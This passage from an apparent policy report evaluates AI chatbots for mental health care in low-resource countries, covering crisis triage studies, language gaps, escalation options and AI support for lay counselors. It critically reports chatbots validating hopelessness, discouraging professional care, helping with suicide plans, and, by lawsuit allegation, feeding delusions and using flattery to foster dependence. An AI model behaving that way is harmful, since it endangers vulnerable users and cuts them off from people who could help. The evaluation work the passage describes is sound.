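*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots can tell how soon a person needs care. Its 112 fictional cases, written with the help of an AI model, covered suicidality, depression, psychosis, mania, eating disorders, substance use and confusion. Some involved danger from other people or to a user's dependents. For each case, the chatbot received one long message with all the relevant facts and chose between routine care, an assessment within a week, an assessment within 24 to 48 hours, and immediate help.

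In 415 emergency trials, the chatbots recommended immediate help about 94% of the time. In the other 23, they advised an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. Of their 786 wrong answers across all cases, 763 were too urgent. They gave the right answer for only 20% of the cases that could wait up to a week, and they called nearly half of the cases that needed an assessment within 24 to 48 hours emergencies. The cases were hard for people too, since two clinicians judging the same case agreed only 63% of the time.

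In the missed emergencies, the chatbots often recognized that someone was deteriorating severely or could no longer protect themselves, but played down the urgency because the person was not actively suicidal or violent. This suggests that they respond better to suicide risk than to other dangers, including some forms of psychosis or abuse. Their stated confidence would not help staff find the mistakes, because they reported high confidence in 96% of their answers, including all 23 missed emergencies.

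Newer models were not reliably better than older ones. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared an older and a newer version from each of four model families. Overall accuracy rose by 25 percentage points for Gemini Pro and 7 for Grok, but fell by 5 for Claude Sonnet and 3 for GPT-5. The share of emergencies recognized changed by at most 7 points, or two cases out of 28.

These results probably overstate how well the chatbots would perform in practice. The typical test message was more than 500 words long and left out nothing important, while a real person might write one line and need several careful questions. The researchers also tested the underlying models rather than consumer products, which can behave differently. In a test they cite, ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, underestimated 52% of emergencies, though those cases were mostly not psychiatric.

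### Risk that builds over a conversation

Chatbots can also respond well at first and get worse as the conversation continues. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested six products in 960 simulated conversations of 20 turns each. Most of the researchers work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. An AI model played six people in crisis, from a teenage boy to an elderly widow, who had suicidal thoughts in half of the conversations and a suicide plan in the rest. A second AI model counted harmful behaviors in the replies, such as agreeing that things were hopeless, discouraging professional care or helping with the plan.

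Replika and Character.AI are companion apps, built for friendship or role-play. The researchers tested three Character.AI characters, including one presented as a therapist.

| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviors | Average number per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | – |
| Replika | 76.7% | 12.0 |
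| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 12.0 |
| Character.AI, best friend | 85.0% | 15.9 |
| Character.AI, bully | 86.7% | 17.4 |
| Character.AI, therapist | 92.5% | 15.1 |

Even the two safest products behaved harmfully at least once in nearly half of the conversations. But the gap between products is far too large for a difference in scoring to plausibly explain. The character called a therapist had the highest rate of repeated harm.

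Detecting the danger did not make a product safe. Grok 4.3 detected the risk in 85% of conversations and still behaved harmfully over and over in most of them. When the simulated person moved from suicidal thoughts to a plan, GPT-5.5's rate of repeated harm fell from 23% to 10%, while Grok's rose from 65% to 100%. For a buyer, how a tool responds to suicidal users therefore matters more than whether it can detect them.

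GPT-5.4, the AI model that scored the conversations, is made by the same company as GPT-5.5, which could have biased the comparison. Experts reviewed the definitions GPT-5.4 used but not its scores. The test also did not include any of the free, downloadable models that a charity might run cheaply.

In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026), a Character.AI therapist gradually stopped challenging a simulated patient's self-hatred and began to agree with it. In the simulation, the patient then died by suicide. The study also compared two versions of ChatGPT. The version with instructions for a particular style of therapy checked for risk more often than the plain one, but the two responded almost identically once they had identified a crisis. Better instructions may therefore improve detection without improving the response.

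It is hard to say how much chatbots have improved since 2025, because researchers keep changing the tests. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) summarizes two studies from 2025. In one, six well-known models mostly behaved safely, but few consistently offered practical support or kept the conversation open. In the other, an open model called OLMo-2 became less likely to invite further conversation as signs of suicide risk accumulated. GPT-5.5 improved when the danger became explicit, which looks like progress on this problem, but Grok 4.3, which is just as recent, got worse. Because a newer model isn't necessarily safer, whoever chooses one for a tool has to look at results for that version.

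Even a small charity could now afford to run some of these tests. VERA-MH (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) simulates conversations between a chatbot and 100 fictional users with different levels of suicide risk. An AI judge rates whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it directly, guided the person to human care, stayed supportive and was clear about its limits. The judge's ratings agree with clinicians' about as well as clinicians agree with one another. Testing one company's model costs about $220.

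But VERA-MH rates only the text of the conversation and, by design, excludes any alert sent to staff. A chatbot could score perfectly by urging people to call a helpline that doesn't exist where they live. Its simulated users are mostly American and write in English, and detection may be worse in other languages.

Psychosis has received less attention than suicide. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) applies a similar method to users who show signs of psychosis. General health tests rarely cover self-harm or suicidal thoughts. According to *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), these topics make up less than 0.7% of the questions in the tests it reviewed, and only 9 of the 73 questions about suicidal thoughts came from tests that resemble a chat.

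### What plaintiffs allege about deployed chatbots

Simulations can't show what happens to real people, and much of the public information about that comes from lawsuits. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI, as Florida had in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the main charge is that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful, especially to children. The states say that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also argue that its flattery and imitation of emotion are meant to keep people dependent on it. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), Arizona alleges that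 ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in parents, authorities or friends. If that is true, it could keep a teenager in danger from reaching someone who can help.

In its reply, quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI says it has "built industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. It also says that no system can be perfect and that it will keep adding safeguards. In August the company introduced a version for teenagers with parental controls. Fortune notes that all of the states' examples may predate that version, but the states doubt that the current product is any safer. The watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections don't work as intended.

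One private lawsuit concerns a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. According to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), his father alleges that the boy told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. The father's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say that the boy had no history of mental illness and that the chatbot drew him into philosophical conversations that presented death as freedom. If the complaint is accurate, the danger was easy to recognize because the boy had stated it plainly, but no warning reached anyone who could help, even though Lebanon has a national suicide hotline.

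Other cases involve psychosis and mania. Tech Justice Law represents two adults who say months of conversations with ChatGPT made them psychotic. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports on a man with bipolar disorder who says the chatbot deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. CBS News's *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers another case, in which a mother blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death.

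The Lebanese case is one of 33 that a San Francisco court is handling together. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from the stricter rules for products. The courts have yet to decide these cases, and the plaintiffs chose which parts of long chat histories to include in their complaints. The complaints also don't show how common such harm is, or how many people a chatbot has talked out of an attempt. But they describe the same failures that researchers found in simulations, such as agreement with hopeless or delusional beliefs, so it would be unwise to dismiss these cases as freak events.

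### What false alarms cost

Suppose 10,000 people use a tool and 100 of them (1%) are at acute risk of suicide. A detector that catches 90% of those at risk produces 90 true alerts and misses 10 people. If it also flags 5% of the other 9,900 users, it adds 495 false alerts. Staff have 585 alerts to check, of which only about one in six or seven is real. At 30 minutes each, checking them takes about 290 hours.

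The workload depends heavily on who uses the tool and how often it raises false alarms. The second check in the table is a follow-up, such as a direct question from the tool about suicidal plans. It confirms 90% of true alerts and wrongly confirms 20% of false ones.

| Situation, per 10,000 users | True alerts | False alerts | People missed | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% at acute risk, 5% false alarms | 90 | 495 | 10 | 293 |
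| 1% at acute risk, 1% false alarms | 90 | 99 | 10 | 95 |
| 1% at acute risk, 5% false alarms, second check | 81 | 99 | 19 | 90 |
| 5% at acute risk, 5% false alarms | 450 | 475 | 50 | 463 |
| 0.06% at acute risk, 5% false alarms | 5 | 500 | 1 | 253 |

The last row uses roughly the rate at which Shamiri's staff found high-risk students. Even with a detector that looks accurate on paper, about 99% of alerts in that population would be false, and staff would soon stop believing them. The same detector would be far more useful in a clinic that treats people with severe depression.

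A second check saves about 200 hours but nearly doubles the number of people the tool misses. Some people deny suicidal thoughts when asked directly, especially if they fear what will happen next. When a user denies them, the tool could monitor that user more closely instead of dropping the alert, for example by asking again the next day.

These figures also cover only one round of checks. If the tool checked every user once a week and produced as many alerts each time, reading them would take about eight full-time staff. In Kenya, group leaders flagged about 127 students per 10,000, and caseworkers confirmed fewer than a quarter of those. People who know a student may raise fewer false alarms than software does, or they may miss more students in danger.

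A ministry that can't pay for eight staff has to decide what to give up. It could raise the threshold so that only the clearest emergencies produce an alert, shorten each check, or limit the number of users. The worst choice is to leave the detector as it is and let alerts pile up, because users may believe someone is reading the alerts.

### When there is no hotline or ambulance

Most chatbots respond to a crisis by telling the user to call a helpline or emergency services. *$5 Million to Test If AI Chatbots Fail Users in Crisis* (Vota, 2026) describes a study in which leading models gave answers that were generic or wrong for the user's location, especially in self-harm scenarios. A developer can fix wrong phone numbers by keeping a list for each country and testing it, but that doesn't help where there are no such services to call.

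Where attempting suicide is a crime, an automatic alert to the authorities could lead to an arrest, and users who know this will hide their thoughts from the tool. In 2023, WHO counted at least 23 countries with such laws. Kenya was one of them until its High Court struck down the law in January 2025. The maker should check the law before launch, keep alerts away from the police where attempts are punished, and store as little identifying information about suicidal users as it can.

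A safety plan is one form of help that doesn't need a hospital or a hotline. It is a short list, written while the person is calm, of their warning signs, things that help, people to contact and ways to put dangerous items out of reach. Shamiri uses safety plans at every level of risk. A tool could help someone write one and store it on their phone for use offline. But in Kenya a caseworker wrote the plan with the student and followed up. A plan made with a chatbot is weaker unless somebody checks that the person is using it, and putting pesticides or pills out of reach often takes a second person.

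The person who helps could be a relative or friend whom the user names when they sign up. The tool would ask the user for permission to contact that person in an emergency and agree on what the message will reveal. A relative can reach the house in minutes, which no call center can, but can also be the source of the danger. A woman whose husband beats her, or a teenager whose parents would throw him out, needs to be able to name someone else and to say whom the tool must never contact. Otherwise, an alert could put them in more danger. Relatives also need instructions, since most people don't know what to do when they learn that someone they love may be suicidal.

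A nurse at the nearest clinic can see the person and may know the family. The clinic has to agree in advance to respond to alerts, and the nurse needs time to do so, some training, a phone and a clinician to consult. Few clinics could check hundreds of alerts, so the tool or a remote team would need to filter them first. The nurse is probably at home at night, so the plan needs to cover those hours too.

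A regional call center can take calls at night and spread the cost of specialists across many districts. Its staff can assess things a chatbot handles badly, such as whether a confused message is a sign of psychosis. They still need a nurse, relative or volunteer near the person to do what can't be done by phone, such as taking away a bottle of pesticide.

If a place has none of these, the tool can keep the person talking, help them make a plan and encourage them to tell someone they trust. That may save lives, but it isn't escalation. When people sign up, the tool should tell them that it can't send anyone to help.

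### Tele MANAS as a shared backstop

India has a national service similar to the regional call center. The health ministry launched Tele MANAS, a free mental health phone line, in October 2022. It has more than 50 centers covering every state and territory. Trained counselors answer calls in about 20 languages and can transfer a caller to a mental health specialist, and from there to a video consultation or a public service in the caller's district.

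This line solves much of the problem of connecting an AI tool's users in India to a person. A small charity could never staff a line day and night in 20 languages, but it can connect its users to this one. The counselors who answer also have some ability to act, because they are backed by specialists and linked to district services. A country with a national line like this can accept tools that would be too dangerous elsewhere, because their makers don't each have to build one.

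How the tool connects a user to a counselor matters a great deal. The simplest option is to display the number, 14416, and let the user call. People in crisis often won't, and neither the tool nor the counselor would be alerted. A better version would start the call from inside the app with the user's consent and send the counselor a short summary, so the user doesn't have to start over with a stranger. The next day, the tool would ask whether they got through. It would be best for a counselor to call the user, but that requires an agreement with Tele MANAS about privacy, response times and who is responsible if nobody answers.

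The helpline must also have enough capacity for the people a tool refers. Tele MANAS had taken more than two million calls by the middle of 2025, an average of roughly 2,000 a day. A tool with a million users and the detector from the earlier example would produce 58,500 alerts in a single round of checks, equal to about a month of calls to the helpline. A second check would cut that to 18,000, or nine days of calls. If several popular apps sent users to the helpline without warning it first, people who called on their own would wait longer, including some in greater danger than the users the apps sent.

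A company that wants to use Tele MANAS as its backup should filter its alerts, tell the helpline how many callers to expect and pay for the extra counselors. Even then, what happens after the call depends on the district. A counselor can persuade a suicidal farmer to accept help that night, but someone nearby has to be awake, willing and able to reach him.

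## Does the tool work in the languages and on the phones people have?

Tele MANAS callers can speak to a counselor in about 20 languages. A person who has only an AI tool depends on how well it handles their language, and researchers have mostly tested English. Of the 201 studies reviewed in *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction*, 153 used English data, 29 used Chinese and 7 used Arabic. About half of the English studies did not state the language of their data. Crisis tests have a similar limit, and *Between Help and Harm* warns that its findings may not apply beyond English.

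In allAfrica's *AI Chatbots Can Boost Public Health in Africa*, researchers report that most of these tools in Africa exist in only a few languages, mainly English and French.

### How far other languages lag behind English

In *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets*, Xu and Abdullah (2026) had an AI therapist interview 12 simulated patients in each of four languages. Five models then compared pairs of interviews and picked the more depressed patient. The table shows how often they were right when they made a choice. Guessing would be right about half the time.

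| Model | English | Bengali | Hindi | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 95% | 92% | 88% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94% | 91% | 83% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 98% | 63% | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89% | 71% | 73% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 45% | 65% | 76% |

In Bengali, the first two models lost about three points compared with English. The other three, small free models that a charity might run on its own computer, lost between 18 and 39 points. Their mistakes were also more serious. In Bengali, 77% of DeepSeek-R1-8B's errors confused patients from different severity categories, which never happened in English.

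No clinician or native speaker checked these interviews, so some of the gap may come from unconvincing patients rather than poor judgment. But small models also do badly with text from real people. In *Large Language Models for Mental Health*, Raihan, Puspo and colleagues (2026) tested older models on social media posts. Their measure, the F1 score, runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms. At detecting depression in Bengali posts, GPT-4o scored 0.86 and Ministral 8B scored 0.43. After software translated the posts into English and back, the scores fell to 0.79 and 0.29, so machine translation can remove some of the signs a model needs.

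Giving good advice is harder than detecting problems. *Guiding Language Models to Be More Empathetic* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026) compares answers that psychologists and three AI models gave in Bengali to Bangladeshi people's accounts of their problems. Another AI model scored the answers from 1 to 5. All three AI models did best on clear language and worst on cultural fit, where they averaged 3.6 to 3.9, against 4.6 for the psychologists. In cases of self-destructive thoughts, the models scored 3.1 to 3.7 on cultural fit, and the psychologists scored 4.8. The psychologists answered different cases from the models, and an AI judge may itself misjudge cultural fit. Still, the pattern is worrying because users may trust fluent advice that doesn't suit their lives.

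The evidence on safety in African languages is less direct. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, checked small open models for the internal signal that accompanies harmful requests in English. In Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, harmful requests usually produced less than 10% of that signal. They didn't examine the models' replies, so the study doesn't show how often the models would respond dangerously.

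### Is the gap narrowing?

For large models, the gap between English and African languages has narrowed a lot on general knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports accuracy on science questions translated into five African languages. Between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, accuracy rose from 26% to 75% in Hausa, from 27% to 66% in Yoruba and from 62% to 87% in Swahili. English rose from 80% to 95%, so the gap for Swahili fell from 18 points to 8.

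Later gains look smaller. According to Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance*, the reasoning version of GPT-5 was slightly better than its predecessor, o3, in Bengali, Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba. The standard version was slightly worse than o3 in all 13 languages tested.

A model that can answer science questions in Hausa may still miss a hint that a user is suicidal, and no comparable series of mental health results exists for African languages. The largest models have mostly closed the language gap, but a charity that picks a small model to save money may still get a tool that has it.

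### Mixed languages and Roman letters

Many people mix languages or type their own language in Roman letters. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) studied WhatsApp messages to an Indian maternal health charity and found that 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones were in Roman letters. One woman combined English and Hindi to ask what to do in the eighth month of pregnancy. GPT-4o classified her question as too vague, although it correctly classified a similar question in Marathi script.

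Four leading models sorted messages into emergencies, non-emergencies and messages with too little information. They correctly classified 83% of non-emergencies written in Indian scripts and 67% of those in Roman letters, but missed about a third of emergencies in either script. These were medical messages, so the figures don't carry over directly to suicide risk. But real messages were short and vague, unlike the detailed cases on which chatbots recognized 94% of psychiatric emergencies.

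Converting Roman-letter messages into Indian scripts first is a simple way to partly fix the script problem. When GPT-4o did this conversion, its overall score rose from 75.9 to 80.1, and the score of another model, Qwen3, rose from 70.5 to 78.0.

Chatbots can also reply in the wrong language. In *Beyond Bilingual* (2026), people who speak four languages chatted with GPT-5.5 or Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers didn't rely on the models to choose the reply language, because earlier research had found that models choose unreliably when users mix languages. A developer can let users set the language, but someone who discusses work in English and grief in Swahili may not want to pick one.

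### What "anxiety" leaves out

Even an accurate translation can lose part of what a person means. An idiom of distress is a community's usual way of expressing suffering, and it often implies a cause and a remedy. University of Toronto's *U of T-led project explores use of AI* gives the example of a Bangladeshi client who can't sleep, worries constantly and describes the feeling as "manoshik chap", or "tension". If a model translates the phrase as "anxiety" or "depression", its economic, social and spiritual meanings are lost.

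The Shona word *kufungisisa*, "thinking too much", can describe a symptom or explain why someone is ill. A woman who uses it may be thinking about a debt, her husband's drinking or an HIV diagnosis. A chatbot that translates the word as "anxiety" might offer her a breathing exercise, whereas a Friendship Bench counselor would ask what she is thinking about and help her plan what to do.

The clinical categories are still useful. In Harare, the Friendship Bench reduced symptoms on both a local questionnaire and the PHQ-9, so the local and clinical descriptions can apply to the same person. A tool needs to recognize possible depression and keep the person's own account of what is wrong.

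Idioms also affect safety. Bridgehead's *Vital Signs* quotes Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende, who heads the AI lab at Makerere University in Uganda, as saying that words such as "suicidal" and "depression" don't exist in some local languages. A detector trained on the English words could miss a clear warning. Her lab is therefore using calls to a Ugandan hospital's helpline to train AI in languages such as Swahili and Luganda, according to Mexico Business News' *From Chatbots to Clinics*.

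### Local instructions and local testing

The easiest way to localize a chatbot is to tell it to act like a Kenyan counselor or speak to a Bangladeshi user. Xu and Abdullah tried something similar with simulated patients, changing only the nationality and language in an English description, and concluded that this doesn't reliably preserve the signs of depression. They tested patients rather than counselors, but their result is a reason to check any tool adapted this way.

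A more thorough adaptation changes the treatment itself. *An Ubuntu-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Cognitive Behavioral Mental Health Dialogue* (Forane, Ezugwu and colleagues, 2026) rewrites CBT for South Africa around Ubuntu, a philosophy that emphasizes community and connection. The chatbot uses respectful titles such as "Mama" and "Tata" and can refer to the Bible or to ancestors. Psychologists reviewed it, but the researchers have not tested it with users. References to ancestors may comfort some South Africans but seem presumptuous or offensive to others.

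Local people can also help decide what information to build into the software. Hasan, SP and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Mental Health Counseling Support in Bangladesh using Culturally-Grounded Knowledge*, worked with lay counselors, clinicians and people who had experienced mental illness. Together they mapped how problems connect, for example how economic hardship leads to lost sleep, which a person may then see as a spiritual affliction. Their system advises counselors rather than clients, but a tool for clients could use the same kind of map.

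None of this replaces validation, which means checking the tool against independent judgments of the people who will use it. For a screening tool, clinicians interview a sample of local people in their own language and compare their diagnoses with the tool's scores. For a treatment, researchers measure whether local users improve. Two projects are starting down this path:

- Wellcome's *FarajaMH* describes a screening model that African researchers are developing with clinical notes and conversations from Kenya and Tanzania.
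- Imperial College London's *Wysa and Imperial to test AI mental health tool for girls* describes a planned test of an adapted chatbot in rural India.

### Who has a phone, and who else reads it

Even a tool that works in someone's language won't help if they can't get online or read its messages. Most people in low-income countries are offline. The mobile industry association GSMA estimated in 2024 that women in low- and middle-income countries were 14% less likely than men to use mobile internet. UNESCO counts more than 700 million adults who lack basic literacy, most of them women.

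A phone in the house doesn't guarantee access either. Users of a free chatbot still pay for data, airtime and electricity (Spencer and Masboungi, 2025, *Enabling access or automating empathy?*). In rural India, families also control what girls can use, according to a Wellcome statement quoted in Felix, Imperial's student newspaper.

A shared phone can make the tool dangerous. Spencer and Masboungi studied chatbots for survivors of gender-based violence in wars and humanitarian emergencies. They warn that relatives, including the abuser, may share or monitor a woman's phone. If her husband finds a conversation about leaving him, he may attack her. Some countries also require services to report rape to the police, so data from a chatbot could start a case she doesn't want.

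Chatbots may also lead people to trust them more than they should. The Kenya Red Cross advertises its chatbot, ChatCare, as confidential, but tells users in the chatbot's terms not to share personal or sensitive information. When one of the researchers posed as a survivor and described violence to a chatbot, it repeatedly replied that its servers seemed to be down. The researchers conclude that the benefits of such chatbots don't yet outweigh the risks for survivors in these settings.

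Some features that protect one user can endanger another. A safety plan stored on the phone helps a suicidal man who has no signal, but an abuser could read it. A message the next day asking whether a woman reached the helpline would reveal to anyone holding the phone that she had tried. Before storing or sending anything, a tool should ask whether other people use the phone. It should let users turn off notifications, hide the app's name and delete conversations quickly. These measures don't protect a woman whose partner demands to see her phone without warning, and a sudden gap in the message history may make him suspicious. She may be safer talking to a nurse during a routine clinic visit.

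### Voice, text-message and offline versions

Other versions of a tool can reach people who can't use a chat app, but each has its own weaknesses.

| Version | Who it could add | Main weakness | What another person could discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text messages | People with a basic phone and no internet | Users must read and write, and may pay for each message | Messages left in the inbox |
| Voice calls | People who can't read | The software must understand local speech, and long calls use airtime | The number in the call log, or the conversation itself |
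| Offline app | Smartphone owners with little data or a poor signal | The phone can only run a small model and may be unable to send an alert | The app and anything it stores |

Text messaging suits simple tasks. In South Sudan, a text-message chatbot called AnenaSawa gives information to people who work with survivors of violence and helps them make referrals. Full therapy by text message would be slow and would leave a long written record.

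Voice tools remove the need to read, but they don't automatically reach people with little schooling. In a survey of people who had called a mental health phone line in Uganda, most respondents were men, most spoke English, and about two-thirds had education beyond secondary school. Users also need a private place to talk, which is hard to find in a one-room house.

An offline tool keeps conversations off a company's servers, which *Performance of Open-Source Large Language Models in Psychiatry* lists as an advantage. But it has to run on a small model, and small models had the widest gaps between English and Bengali. For people without a connection, a scripted program that speakers of their language have checked may be better than a generative chatbot.

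### The people missing from the average

These barriers limit what a health ministry can learn from a trial's average result. In the Mexican trial, whose participants were comfortable with digital tools, access to the app reduced the share with at least moderate depression by 12 percentage points. Suppose a district has 1,000 people with depression and 27% of them are online, the same share as in low-income countries overall. If all 270 sign up and the app works as well as it did in Mexico, about 32 fewer people will have at least moderate depression. A ministry that assumed the app would reach all 1,000 would expect 120 fewer.

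The other 730 people get nothing. They are probably poorer and less educated than those who are online, and therefore the least likely to have another source of care. A lay counselor who meets people at a clinic or at home could treat them even if they have no phone or data plan and cannot read.

Averages can also hide failure among people who do take part. If nine in ten participants improve by 0.33 SD and the rest, who struggle with the tool's language, don't improve at all, the average will still be a respectable 0.30 SD. A ministry should ask for results by language, literacy and phone access, and for the number of participants in each group. A trial with only a few participants who share a phone or read with difficulty can't show whether the tool is good enough to be the only provider for those groups.

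## Would the same AI do more good by helping human counselors?

Software could help train lay counselors, support them during treatment and check their work, instead of replacing them. A ministry that compares an AI tool only with no care ignores this option.

Most of the evidence so far comes from fairly simple software, such as animated stories and recorded lessons. Lay counseling programs have tried generative AI mostly in small pilots.

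### Peers with tablets in Pakistan

The strongest evidence comes from a new version of the Thinking Healthy Programme, the CBT that Lady Health Workers gave to depressed women in Pakistan. The original program worked, but the health workers had too many other duties to offer it widely. *Technology-assisted cognitive-behavioral therapy for perinatal depression delivered by lived-experience peers* (Rahman, Malik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether local women with no background in health care could deliver it with the help of an app.

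The peer brings a tablet to the woman's home. Animated characters act out stories about depressed mothers and their families and explain the CBT techniques. The peer chooses stories that fit the woman's problems and pauses them to discuss how they apply to her life. The app works offline, and the woman doesn't need her own device. The characters follow fixed scripts and the peer is there for every session, so the app isn't an AI therapist.

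The researchers randomly assigned 70 village clusters, half to peers who used the app and half to the standard program from health workers. They enrolled 980 pregnant women whom interviewers had diagnosed with depression. Both programs offered eight sessions.

This was a non-inferiority trial, meaning it tested whether the treatment's remission rate was at most 10 percentage points below that of an established one, a margin fixed in advance. In the program's original trial, 77% of treated women recovered, compared with 47% of the others, so a version with a recovery rate 10 points lower would keep two-thirds of the benefit.

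Three months after the birth, 92.3% of the women with peers had recovered, compared with 83.5% of those with health workers. The data were compatible with an advantage of 4 to 14 percentage points, so the new version easily met the standard. By six months the rates were 92.0% and 89.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Peers with the app may speed up recovery without changing how many women eventually recover. Anxiety and disability did not differ between the groups at three or six months.

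The trial changed the counselors and the technology at the same time, so it can't show how much the app contributed. The peers might have done as well with a paper manual. The recovery rates also leave out 78 women who lost their babies and left the trial, some of whom were probably still depressed. A review of 11 studies, *Effectiveness of psychological interventions for reducing depressive symptoms among women* (Boka, Gela and Tesfaye, 2026), also found good results for peers with technology, but rated the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate.

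The app reduced the need for specialists but didn't remove it. Peers had 18 hours of training, and more experienced peers supervised them in groups. A specialist supervised the experienced peers remotely. Domestic violence made two women's mental health worse during the study, one in each arm of the trial, and the program referred both to a public health facility.

### Cheaper training for more counselors

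Software can also teach people to counsel. The Mental Health for All Lab's *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of digital approaches for training frontline health workers* summarizes a trial with 339 community health workers in rural Madhya Pradesh, India. Each worker took a classroom course, digital lessons, or digital lessons with remote coaching on how to deliver behavioral activation, the treatment from the later Goa trial. At least 87% of each group finished the course, and knowledge improved in all three. Workers without coaching learned slightly less, though the difference could be due to chance.

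Miller reports in *Bringing Depression Treatment to Texas With Lessons Learned in India* that training a counselor cost $209 in a classroom, $150 with digital lessons and coaching, and $121 with digital lessons alone. But the trial's main outcome was a multiple-choice test, according to *Applying Human-Centered Design in Global Mental Health to Improve Reach*, so it doesn't show whether the cheaper courses produce counselors whose patients recover.

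Training more people also doesn't guarantee more treatment. *Scaling up the task-sharing of an evidence-based psychological treatment for depression* (Agrawal, Sood and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that used digital training in three districts of the same state. Of the 1,001 health workers who completed the course, only 458 treated anyone. Tight budgets, constraints in the health system and existing workloads held back the rest.

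Those 458 workers treated 2,208 patients, or about five each. At $150 per trainee, training all 1,001 workers would cost about $68 per patient treated. If every trained worker had seen five patients, it would have cost about $30 per patient. Paying health workers for their time and reducing their other duties would have done more in this program than better training software.

Generative AI could add realistic practice to training, for instance by playing a suicidal patient before a trainee meets a real one. Lawrence, Wiltsey Stirman and colleagues (2025), in *A Case for Leveraging Generative AI to Expand and Enhance Training*, argue that this is much less risky than a therapy chatbot, because no one in distress is talking to the AI. Thousands of American veterans have used one such tool, HomeTeam, to practice supporting one another. But three of the five authors work for Google and one works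 for ReflexAI, which makes such training tools. Their evidence from HomeTeam is mostly about how many people used it and what they thought of it.

The *Mental Health and AI Field Guide* (2025), by Google, Grand Challenges Canada and the McKinsey Health Institute, suggests ways for lay counseling programs to use AI in training and supervision. It acknowledges that there have been only a few pilots and that many of its ideas are still theoretical.

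### A chatbot between sessions

People in behavioral activation have homework, such as planning an enjoyable activity and recording their mood. In India they usually write it in a paper workbook, which is easy to lose, is hard to keep private and can't send reminders. PracticePal, a scripted chatbot in Hindi, sends reminders, plays short videos and records what the patient has done. The counselor gets a weekly summary, so she can see who has stopped doing the homework and raise it at the next visit.

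*A Conversational Agent (PracticePal)* (Agrawal, 2025) describes a pilot with 30 patients and 15 counselors. Every patient completed treatment, and the average PHQ-9 score fell from 13 to 4. The pilot had no comparison group, but the program in three districts gives some idea of what happens without the chatbot. Almost 98% of its patients completed treatment, and their average score on a nearly identical questionnaire fell from 13 to 6. Most of the improvement in the pilot would probably have happened with counseling alone.

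The researchers also gave each patient a smartphone, partly because many households had only one. A program that relied on patients' own phones would probably be used less, while providing phones would add to its cost.

### Software that scores counselors' sessions

Supervision is harder to automate. At the Shamiri Institute in Kenya, each supervisor oversees about ten young group leaders and has no time to listen to every session. The institute's shamiriAI system transcribes recordings in English, Swahili and Sheng, a slang that mixes the two. It then removes names and uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general AI model, to score six aspects of fidelity to the program from 1 to 7. The supervisor gets the scores with suggestions and decides what to tell the group leader.

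*Automated Fidelity Monitoring of Lay-Delivered Mental Health Interventions Using Large Language Models* (Lilan, 2026) tested the system with 47 group leaders and 52 recorded sessions. The transcripts had about one error for every three words, though they usually preserved the general meaning. The table compares the AI's scores with the average of two human raters' scores.

| Aspect of the session | AI average | Human average | Scores within one point |
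|---|---|---|---|
| Covered the required parts | 3.2 | 6.1 | 6% |
| Clarity | 4.5 | 5.9 | 40% |
| Thoroughness | 4.8 | 5.8 | 40% |
| Followed the right content for that week | 5.5 | 5.8 | 79% |
| Skill in leading the group | 6.5 | 5.9 | 71% |
| Avoided unrelated material | 6.3 | 6.1 | 73% |

The most serious error concerns the required parts, which include explaining confidentiality and its exceptions. A supervisor who trusted the AI would think most group leaders were leaving out essential material. Lilan suggests that the AI was matching scripted phrases, while the human raters accepted paraphrases, and that poor audio caused it to miss short remarks.

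Lilan describes the system as good enough to help supervisors check for the right content and for unrelated material. That may be too generous. The human raters gave nearly every session a high score, so the AI could come within a point of their scores without distinguishing better sessions from worse ones. On a stricter measure of agreement, the AI's scores bore little relation to the human ones on any of the six aspects, although high agreement is hard to reach on that measure when scores vary so little. The human raters also agreed only moderately with each other.

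For now, a supervisor could use the system to help choose which recordings to listen to, and add a random sample to catch problems it misses. Newer models may score sessions more accurately. Shamiri plans a randomized trial to test whether supervision with AI improves group leaders' skills or students' mental health.

### When clinicians follow bad advice

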